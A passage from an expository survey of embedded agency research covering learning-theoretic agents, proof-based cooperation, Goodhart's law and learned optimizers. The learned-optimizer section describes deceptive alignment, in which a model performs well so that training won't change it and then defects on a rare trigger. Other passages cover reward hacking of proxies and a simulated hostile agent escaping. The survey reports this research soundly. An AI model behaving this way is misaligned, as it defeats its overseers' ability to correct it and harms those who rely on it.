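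One response to traps is to assume that the world is forgiving. Kosoy speculated that people survive partly because a small group finds it hard to destroy everything, and because each stage of exploration teaches them enough to handle the dangers of the next. A critic objected that people avoid nuclear war by thinking about it, not by trial and error. If an agent gave a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial, and acted on a hypothesis drawn at random, weighted by probability, it would start a nuclear war 5% of the time. Kosoy replied that the agent should already have learned enough in earlier stages to avoid the war, but she conceded that this assumption might just amount to assuming that the world is learnable.

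Another response is for the agent to start with actions known to be safe and use them to discover other safe actions. The agent is then judged only against the best policy it could have discovered this way. Kosoy considers this limited, because an agent with a rich set of hypotheses can rarely be certain that a new action is safe.

### Learning mathematics instead

Kosoy's later definition of learning for physicalist agents gives up on general guarantees about the physical world. The agent instead learns facts about computable mathematics, meaning what various programs output. It can run most programs again and again without lasting harm, so it can afford mistakes. The design has three parts:

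1. During training, the *Learner* chooses programs and sends them to the *Simulator*, which runs them and reports the results. A program might be a rough simulation of a plan.
2. When training ends, the Learner writes a program for the *Controller*.
3. The Controller is connected to the agent's sensors and actions. It runs the program and deals with the outside world.

The agent has a fixed prior about how the physical universe depends on mathematics. For each hypothesis in some class of hypotheses about mathematics, the agent's regret if that hypothesis is true must stay below a bound that shrinks to zero as its computing resources grow. Kosoy argues that an agent that learns enough mathematics will come close to the plan that is best according to its prior.

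As an invented example, suppose a panel has two buttons that work like actions A and B in the trap. Button A is the good one if a certain large number is prime, and otherwise B is. The Simulator can test the number, so the agent can learn which button to press before it touches the panel. If a hidden coin toss decided which button was good instead, no calculation would help. The agent could choose the best button according to its prior and still get −1 forever. The guarantee covers how well the agent works out the consequences of its beliefs about physics, but it doesn't ensure that those beliefs are true.

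This approach also changes where non-realizability arises. In her 2023 account of *metacognitive agents*, which learn by running programs, Kosoy notes that a simple hypothesis can describe a computable physical world exactly, apart from uncertainty about what programs do. But no computable hypothesis can correctly predict the output of every program. The agent may therefore have a true hypothesis about physics but incomplete beliefs about mathematics.

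The Learner must choose some of its tests at random. Otherwise Murphy, the imaginary opponent in infra-Bayesianism, could make a program behave well on exactly the cases the Learner will check. But randomness creates a problem when there are many copies of the agent. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing an unlucky sample, at least one in 10,000 almost certainly will. Kosoy's definition therefore allows judging the agent by a slightly different policy, with a penalty for the difference. A policy that never draws the unlucky sample differs by only 0.001, so the penalty is 0.001.

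The definition also ignores the side effects of running programs on the Simulator, including physical effects on the world and any harm to minds inside a simulation. Kosoy excludes them because an agent that had to account for every side effect couldn't experiment freely. She defends this with a notion of fairness that says we should judge an agent by its decisions and not by how it reaches them.

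That exclusion brings back some dualism, because the definition treats thinking as if it happened outside the world, while an embedded agent's thoughts are physical events. Kosoy warned in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that an agent convinced that computation has no side effects might simulate a hostile agent that then escapes. She considers this unlikely during training, when the Learner has no access to outside observations, so nothing inside it could easily learn how to attack the world. The definition does count the effects of the Controller's program. These precautions are reasonable, but they depend on facts about the hardware that the guarantee doesn't cover.

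### Trust and conflict

Regret is calculated from a given reward function. Robust delegation concerns whether a successor pursues the right goal, and a successor can have no regret under the wrong reward function. A related difficulty arises in subsystem alignment, where a program that prints 1 for years before a catastrophic 0, as in the 2018 example, has no regret until it fails.

Kosoy replies that an AI can be compared with an ideal agent that has all of the user's knowledge, including knowledge of what the user values, rather than with an agent that knows the true world. If the AI falls short of this standard, it has failed to learn something relevant from the user. Under her similar 2023 criterion, an AI is aligned if it approximately maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The AI can still know more than the user, since it can start from the user's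 beliefs and gather further evidence.

The same criterion addresses some hostile parts. In learning theory, such a part may be a hypothesis that the learner has come to trust. An AI whose prior is close enough to the user's shouldn't settle on a hypothesis that the user would reject. For physicalist agents, Kosoy bases this on her unproved conjecture that two such agents with similar priors and mostly shared evidence will reach similar conclusions. For example, if Alice observes Bob closely, simulators who want to deceive her have to simulate Bob too, so a physicalist Bob should take the possibility of a simulation about as seriously as Alice does.

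Guarantees for several agents exist in special cases. If two infra-Bayesian agents have strictly opposed interests, each can treat the other as Murphy, and under suitable assumptions their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. If two identical agents play a symmetric game without independent randomness, each learns that the other makes the same moves, and they settle on the best outcome they can reach by acting alike. Most conflicts, inside an agent or between agents, fall between these extremes. Kosoy thinks deriving classical game theory from learning may not be a reasonable aim.

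These replies make it plausible that some questions of trust can be stated in terms of regret, but they don't show that a learner can make that regret small. Kosoy notes that when rewards depend on things the agent can't observe, ruling out traps no longer ensures that the agent can learn. A betrayal by a trusted successor may also be irreversible, which would make it a trap.

### Single decisions and long runs

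Demski also favours thinking about agents as learners. He argued in an exchange with Wentworth that an agent with limited computing power can't expect to get any particular decision right, only to move in the right direction over time, provided nothing kills it. He thought reflective oracles had largely solved the theory of isolated decisions, at least for agents with unlimited computation, though he admitted this was an overstatement.

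Wentworth wanted to understand single decisions first. People knew that cats pursue goals long before they knew about evolution, and a cat is an agent even though it has a finite life and never converges to optimal behaviour. He expected a theory of such finite agents to make it easier to study the processes that produce them. Demski thought the cat example overstated the case, because even a cat has to learn, but he accepted that long-run guarantees tend to neglect finite problems.

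Demski and Kosoy also disagree about what regret is for. Demski wants notions of regret that capture something he is trying to understand, such as how mathematicians judge a conjecture before anyone proves it. Logical induction helped him with this, whether or not it helps an agent earn more reward. Kosoy doubts that logic has much to do with acting well, and would rather have agents learn about programs by running them. She objects that logical induction has no useful guarantee about speed. She also objects that it learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, whereas an efficient agent would choose what to investigate.

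Garrabrant's frames are further from learning theory, since someone would have to add probabilities and goals before even stating a regret bound.

### Physicalism before its guarantees

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform removed the need for bridge rules without any theorem about how quickly an agent learns. This counts against the idea that progress on embeddedness comes only from learning guarantees.

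The history also partly supports Kosoy. The transform requires Knightian uncertainty, an older idea that she and Appel had brought into reinforcement learning to deal with non-realizable worlds. They also intended their definition of a real memory to make learning results possible.

But other approaches to non-realizability don't lead to physicalism. In *agnostic* learning, for example, the agent competes with the hypothesis closest to the truth, and its regret bound includes a per-step term that grows with the distance between that hypothesis and the true world. Such an agent can cope with a false model and still have fixed inputs and outputs. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she didn't see how to obtain physicalism from any of the alternatives to infra-Bayesianism. If none of them can yield it, solving non-realizability doesn't automatically solve embeddedness, and physicalism adds its own idea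 about what it means for the universe to run a program.

### What would settle the question

A regret theorem for a physicalist agent would be the most direct evidence for the broad claim. It would need to show that an agent with realistic computing power learns fast enough to be useful, in universes that may contain several copies of it. Kosoy's definition requires low regret even given that the agent exists, so a policy can't satisfy it merely because a universe is unlikely to contain the agent. The theorem would be stronger if it also accounted for the important side effects of the agent's computations, because ignoring them all would treat the agent's thinking as if it happened outside the world.

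Decision theory provides another test. Kosoy suspects that her learning agents will eventually behave as functional decision theory recommends when a predictor responds smoothly to small changes in their probabilities. She also considers repeated counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact in place of the coin, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. She expects the agent to refuse to pay if the same digit decides every round, because it can learn that digit, but to pay if each round uses a new one. This behaviour might resolve a tension Demski had noticed between learning from experience and following the policy that looked best at the start. Kosoy has not yet stated the exact condition that separates the two cases.

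The broad claim that embedded agency reduces to learning theory would be doubtful if two agent designs had equally good guarantees by every reasonable measure of regret, but only one could be safely trusted to build a successor. Learning theory would then need a further condition to distinguish them.

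## How far each of the four problems has moved

Regret measures progress only for learning agents, and many of the questions Demski and Garrabrant asked in 2018 were not about learning. A broader test is whether a formalism has removed a faulty assumption, moved it elsewhere or left it in place. By this test, embedded world-models have progressed the most and subsystem alignment the least.

### Decision theory: the five-and-ten problem

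No formalism fully answers the five-and-ten problem. With Cartesian frames and factored sets, the modeller has to specify what each bill would be worth, and with physicalism this has to be part of the agent's hypothesis. Meulemans and colleagues can define an agent's belief about an action it never takes, but only by making an assumption about rare mistakes.

These formalisms still assume a function from actions to outcomes, but it is now part of the modeller's description or the agent's hypotheses. Physicalism's approach to this is the most promising because an agent might learn which hypothesis is right, though nobody has yet proved that it would.

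### Decision theory: cooperation by proof

Researchers have had more success putting Löb's theorem to good use. In the five-and-ten problem, the theorem leads an agent to a self-fulfilling proof that costs the agent $5, but the same kind of proof can make two programs cooperate.

Tennenholtz (2004) considered two programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once and can read each other's source code. They cooperated only if their code was identical, so changing a single character ended the cooperation. Critch (2016) found a more robust method by proving a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

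*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the theorem to a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC searches all proofs of up to $k$ characters for one that shows its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

When DUPOC plays a copy of itself, the search looks circular, since what each program does depends on what it can prove about the other. Critch and his co-authors put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. In fact both copies cooperate if $k$ is large enough. The argument runs roughly as follows:

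1. Let $\Psi$ be the sentence "if the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate".
2. If the agents can verify $\Psi$, they can also verify that they will cooperate.
3. Their code makes them cooperate once they have verified this, so $\Psi$ is true.
4. The steps so far amount to a proof of $\Psi$. The agents can verify it, so they cooperate.

The bounded theorem ensures that the proof is short enough to find. Let $p[k]$ be the statement that two copies with limit $k$ cooperate, and let $\square_k$ mean "there is a proof of at most $k$ characters that". Anyone who reads the code can prove $\square_k\,p[k]\to p[k]$ for every $k$. By Critch's theorem, a single proof then establishes $p[k]$ for every $k$ above some threshold. Applying that proof to a particular $k$ adds only about as many characters as writing $k$ takes, so for large $k$ the resulting proof fits within the limit.

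CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, two copies with a large limit defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC. Against a program that always defects, a CUPOD with a limit of 10 characters cooperates because no proof is that short, while one with a limit of a billion characters finds a proof and defects.

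DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects, provided its proof system is sound. Roughly speaking, it cooperates with any program that always cooperates with opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify. The result still holds with some randomness. If each program cooperates with probability 0.9 after proving that the other cooperates with at least that probability, both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

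This work drops the assumption of unlimited computing power that earlier proofs of such cooperation relied on. The programs still need to read each other's code, and a programmer must specify in advance which action counts as cooperating. Trying proofs in alphabetical order also takes exponential time, although a search that started with the right proof would end almost at once. Even simple pairings remain unsolved. Critch and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates.

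### Decision theory: Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter route to cooperation that doesn't need the sentence $\Psi$. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains it with a group of people, where $x$ means "everyone in the group cooperates". Call the group trustworthy if it cooperates whenever there is a proof that it will, or $\square x\to x$. Payor's lemma is

$$\text{if}\ \vdash\square(\square x\to x)\to x,\ \text{then}\ \vdash x,$$

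where $\vdash$ means that the proof system proves what follows. In words, if the group provably cooperates whenever it is verifiably trustworthy, then it cooperates.

1. If $x$ is true, then so is $\square x\to x$, because an "if" statement with a true conclusion is true.
2. This is provable, so any proof of $x$ yields a proof of $\square x\to x$. In symbols, $\square x\to\square(\square x\to x)$.
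3. By assumption, $\square(\square x\to x)\to x$. Together with step 2 this gives $\square x\to x$, so the group is trustworthy.
4. Steps 1 to 3 prove that it is trustworthy, so it is verifiably trustworthy.
5. By the assumption again, the group cooperates.

Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) uses Payor's Lemma to prove cooperation in groups, and he estimates that the proofs are about three times more efficient than earlier ones.

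The greater hope is that the lemma will carry over to probabilities. In *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (2025), Demski explains why Löb's theorem doesn't carry over. Löb's theorem implies that an agent can trust its belief in $x$ only if it already believes $x$, whereas a forecaster can be confident that a forecast is accurate while giving $x$ a low probability. Demski also considers Löb-based cooperation "very fragile", since it may fail because one participant reasons in a slightly stronger system of arithmetic than the other, even if both are nearly certain that the two systems are sound.

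Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* relies on two axioms that he had not shown to be consistent. Kumar's *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* (2023) gives a proof in an existing logic, but Kumar later added that the post's framing was "somewhat confused". In November 2025, Demski still had no general decision procedure for the probabilistic case. A forum reference page, *Payor’s Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, lists the probabilistic version only as a possibility.

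### Decision theory: updateless agents

Updateless decision theory is meant for any decision problem, but it requires a lot of computation from the agent's earlier self. After ten yes-or-no observations, an ordinary agent with two actions compares two options. An updateless agent has to choose an action in advance for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of observations, so it has $2^{1024}$ policies to compare, or about $10^{308}$. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the earlier self has to do this much larger search even though it knows less.

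Infra-Bayesianism is the clearest advance since 2018. Its update rule removes the conflict between learning from observations and keeping to the original plan. The agent's initial hypotheses must still cover the situations it will meet, but partial coverage is now enough.

The logical version of the problem remains open. An agent discovers mathematical facts just by thinking, and it is unclear how much it should pretend not to know when it chooses a policy. In April 2024 Appel posted the fifth of ten instalments on UDT1.01, a variant of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which he turned to logical inductors. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, was less optimistic in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). One of his examples is an agent that cares more about itself than about its copies. UDT avoids the resulting inconsistencies only by assuming that the agent has no such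 preference.

### Embedded world-models

The strongest new theorems address non-realizability. The infra-Bayesian regret bounds still assume realizability, but only for partial hypotheses, where the assumption is easier to satisfy. Agnostic learning assumes nothing about the environment, but Kosoy and Pathak note that it usually needs an impractical amount of data in reinforcement learning. They describe their own efficient learner as a small step towards the learning theory that AI alignment needs.

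Researchers disagree about how much of the self-reference problem is solved. Reflective oracles gave agents a grain of truth about others of their kind, meaning that they assign nonzero probability to how those agents actually behave. Meulemans and colleagues extended this in 2025 to agents that also predict themselves. Kosoy and Pathak nevertheless wrote in 2026 that the grain of truth problem "remains open despite some recent progress using reflective oracles". They want a general and natural class of strategies that contains its own learner, and presumably don't consider a class that depends on an oracle natural enough. An agent with limited computing power would still need a way to do what the oracle does.

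The main theorem on logical uncertainty predates 2018. No computable probability distribution is consistent with every consequence of a rich enough mathematical theory. A computable prior over such theories therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and its probabilities can swing wildly as proofs arrive. Logical induction avoids this by guarding only against bets that a reasoner could find quickly. For instance, if no fast method predicts the digits of π, a logical inductor eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to each possible value of a distant digit, though there is no useful guarantee of how soon.

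For multi-level models, theorems about natural latents and condensation give conditions under which the variables in two models correspond. No theorem covers when an agent should switch from a crude model to a finer one, or which to revise when the two conflict, so those questions have not advanced since 2018. There has been more progress on the related problem of learning a model that includes the learner, where physicalism removed the need for a bridge rule.

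### Robust delegation: trusting a successor

An agent that builds a more capable successor has to trust it, because the agent can't predict exactly what the successor will do. Someone driving to an unfamiliar city similarly plans the route but trusts their later self with the steering. Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways an agent can get this trust wrong.

The first is the *Löbian obstacle*. Suppose a successor acts only after proving that an action is safe. Before building it, the agent wants to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same proof system, Löb's theorem allows this only for actions the agent could already prove safe itself, so the agent can't approve a successor whose proofs go beyond its own.

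An agent that trusts its successors without a reason faces the *procrastination paradox*. If it must press a button at some point, it can leave the job to tomorrow's self. Tomorrow's self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

The results available in 2018 applied only to limited agents, such as those that accept any outcome above a threshold. In May 2025, Payor published what he called a small tiling result. An agent *tiles* if it approves of successors built on the same principles. The Löbian obstacle remains largely unsolved for agents that look for the best action. Milder optimization doesn't remove it, since a quantilizer has no particular reason to build another quantilizer.

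### Robust delegation: Goodhart's law

A successor also needs a goal, and its designers can usually supply only an imperfect measure of what they want. By Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its connection to the goal once someone optimizes it. Demski and Garrabrant list four mechanisms:

- **Regressional:** the measure is noisy, so the highest scores are partly luck. Players picked for their height will be worse at basketball than the general trend suggests.
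- **Extremal:** strong optimization leads to unusual cases where the old correlation breaks down.
- **Causal:** raising the measure doesn't raise the goal, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't bring rain.
- **Adversarial:** other agents manipulate the measure.

Researchers have since proved theorems about some of these failures. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues asked when increasing a proxy reward can never reduce the true reward. Both rewards are linear functions of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If every randomised policy is available, this linearity means that some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is the same for every policy.

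*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, is about noisy measures. To see why the kind of noise matters, suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score is the true value plus an independent error. The table compares normal errors with the same standard deviation to errors from a standard Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often.

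| Score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | About 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | About 0.02 |

With Cauchy errors, an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error. Kwa and his co-authors prove a similar result for policies that must stay close to a trusted one. If errors are heavy-tailed, such a policy can earn an arbitrarily high measured reward and still be no more useful than the trusted policy. Mild optimization may limit the harm in this case, but it doesn't ensure any benefit.

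These theorems require knowledge of the measure's errors instead of trust in the measure. Demski and Garrabrant had already warned that the standard remedy for regressional errors, a Bayesian estimate, works only if the prior is right. For example, suppose each score is too high or too low by exactly 10. Someone who knows this can infer a true value of 0.5 from a score of 10.5, because the alternative, 20.5, would be very improbable. Someone with the wrong model of the errors can't make this correction. The causal mechanism depends on counterfactuals, so decision theory's open questions apply to it too. Learning normativity would let an agent revise any measure, but there is no proof that the revisions would lead to a good one.

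### Subsystem alignment: learned optimizers

In 2018, subsystem alignment covered any agent whose parts might work against each other. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, one part of an agent forms beliefs and a second part uses them to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable, fooling the first may be easier than doing well. They concluded that a design shouldn't rely on its parts being equally powerful.

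*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three colleagues, concentrated on parts that nobody designed. A training process, the *base optimizer*, searches for a program that scores well on some objective. If the program it finds also searches for ways to achieve an objective, that program is a *mesa-optimizer*. The problem then divides into *outer alignment*, the match between the training objective and what the programmers want, and *inner alignment*, the match between the training objective and the mesa-optimizer's own objective.

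A mismatch can go unnoticed because training rewards only performance. A search for programs that make good pizza might find one that values kneading dough, since kneading dough and making good pizza go together during training. Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimizer performs well so that training won't change it, and pursues its own objective later. If such a program misbehaves only when it sees a signal that appears in one training round in a million, the trainers would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it misbehave in 100,000 rounds.

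This account gave researchers a precise vocabulary but no guarantee. Trainers still judge programs mainly by watching them, and relying on observation caused the trouble in the 2018 example of a program that must never print a 0. The 2019 definition also depends on a program's internal workings, whereas Flint's depends only on behaviour. A solution to Altair's agent structure problem would connect the two definitions.

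### Subsystem alignment: bargaining among parts

Even if an agent knows what its parts want, it needs a way to combine their goals. Garrabrant proposed one in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of posts from late 2022. If part $i$ has utility $U_i$ and weight $w_i$, the agent chooses the option $x$ that maximises

$$\prod_i\mathbb E[U_i(x)]^{w_i}$$

Suppose two equally weighted parts share ten free hours. The first gains 1 unit of utility per hour and the second gains 3. Maximising the sum of their utilities gives every hour to the second part. If the first part gets $h$ hours, the product of their utilities is $h\times3(10-h)$, which is largest when each part gets five. The 3 doesn't change which split is best, so a part can't gain hours by reporting its utility on a larger scale. If either part got no hours, the product would be zero.

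With equal weights, this is the rule John Nash derived in 1950 for bargaining between people. He proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, one of which is that the scale of each person's utility doesn't affect the result. The result does depend on the starting point, so if the second part were sure of two hours anyway and counted only its gains beyond them, the product would be largest with four hours for the first part and six for the second.

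The rule also conflicts with standard expected utility theory. If only one part can have the evening, giving it to either part makes the product zero, while tossing a fair coin to decide gives $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. An agent that maximises a single expected utility never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. Garrabrant accepts this because he wants the agent to treat its parts fairly.

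Geometric rationality supplies the values that Cartesian frames leave out when they describe agents inside agents. But applying it requires someone to have already identified the parts, their utilities and their starting points, which is information a deceptive mesa-optimizer would hide.

### The four problems compared

| Subproblem | Formalism | Proved | Assumed instead | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
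| Decision theory: counterfactuals | Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Basic properties of the bridge transform | A hypothesis about how payoffs depend on the agent's code | How an agent learns that hypothesis |
| Decision theory: cooperation | Bounded Löb's theorem; Payor's lemma | Programs with limited resources can cooperate by proof | Readable code and a known game | A general decision procedure under uncertainty |
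| Decision theory: updatelessness | Infra-Bayesian updating | The best initial plan stays best after an observation | Initial hypotheses that cover later situations | Updatelessness about logic |
| World-models: non-realizability | Infra-Bayesianism | Regret bounds, with an efficient learner in one special case | A true partial hypothesis | Irreversible mistakes |
| World-models: self-reference | Reflective oracles and universal inductors | A grain of truth for agents that predict themselves and each other | An oracle or inductor that all the agents share | Agents with realistic computing power |
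| World-models: logical uncertainty | Logical induction | No quickly computable betting strategy can exploit the beliefs | Unlimited time to improve | Useful guarantees about speed |
| World-models: several levels | Natural latents; condensation | Conditions for translating between models | Shared observables and predictions | When to switch models or revise them |
| Delegation: trust | Proof-based tiling | Limited results, such as for agents with a fixed threshold | A goal that is either met or not | Trust between agents that seek the best action |
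| Delegation: Goodhart's law | Theorems on proxy rewards and noisy scores | When optimizing a proxy can fail | Knowledge of the errors or of the true ranking | Adversarial manipulation |
| Subsystems: learned optimizers | The framework of *Risks from Learned Optimization* | No theorem | Performance in training as evidence of goals | Detecting a hidden objective |
| Subsystems: bargaining | Geometric rationality | Nash's uniqueness theorem, for equal weights | Known parts, utilities and starting points | Parts that hide what they want |
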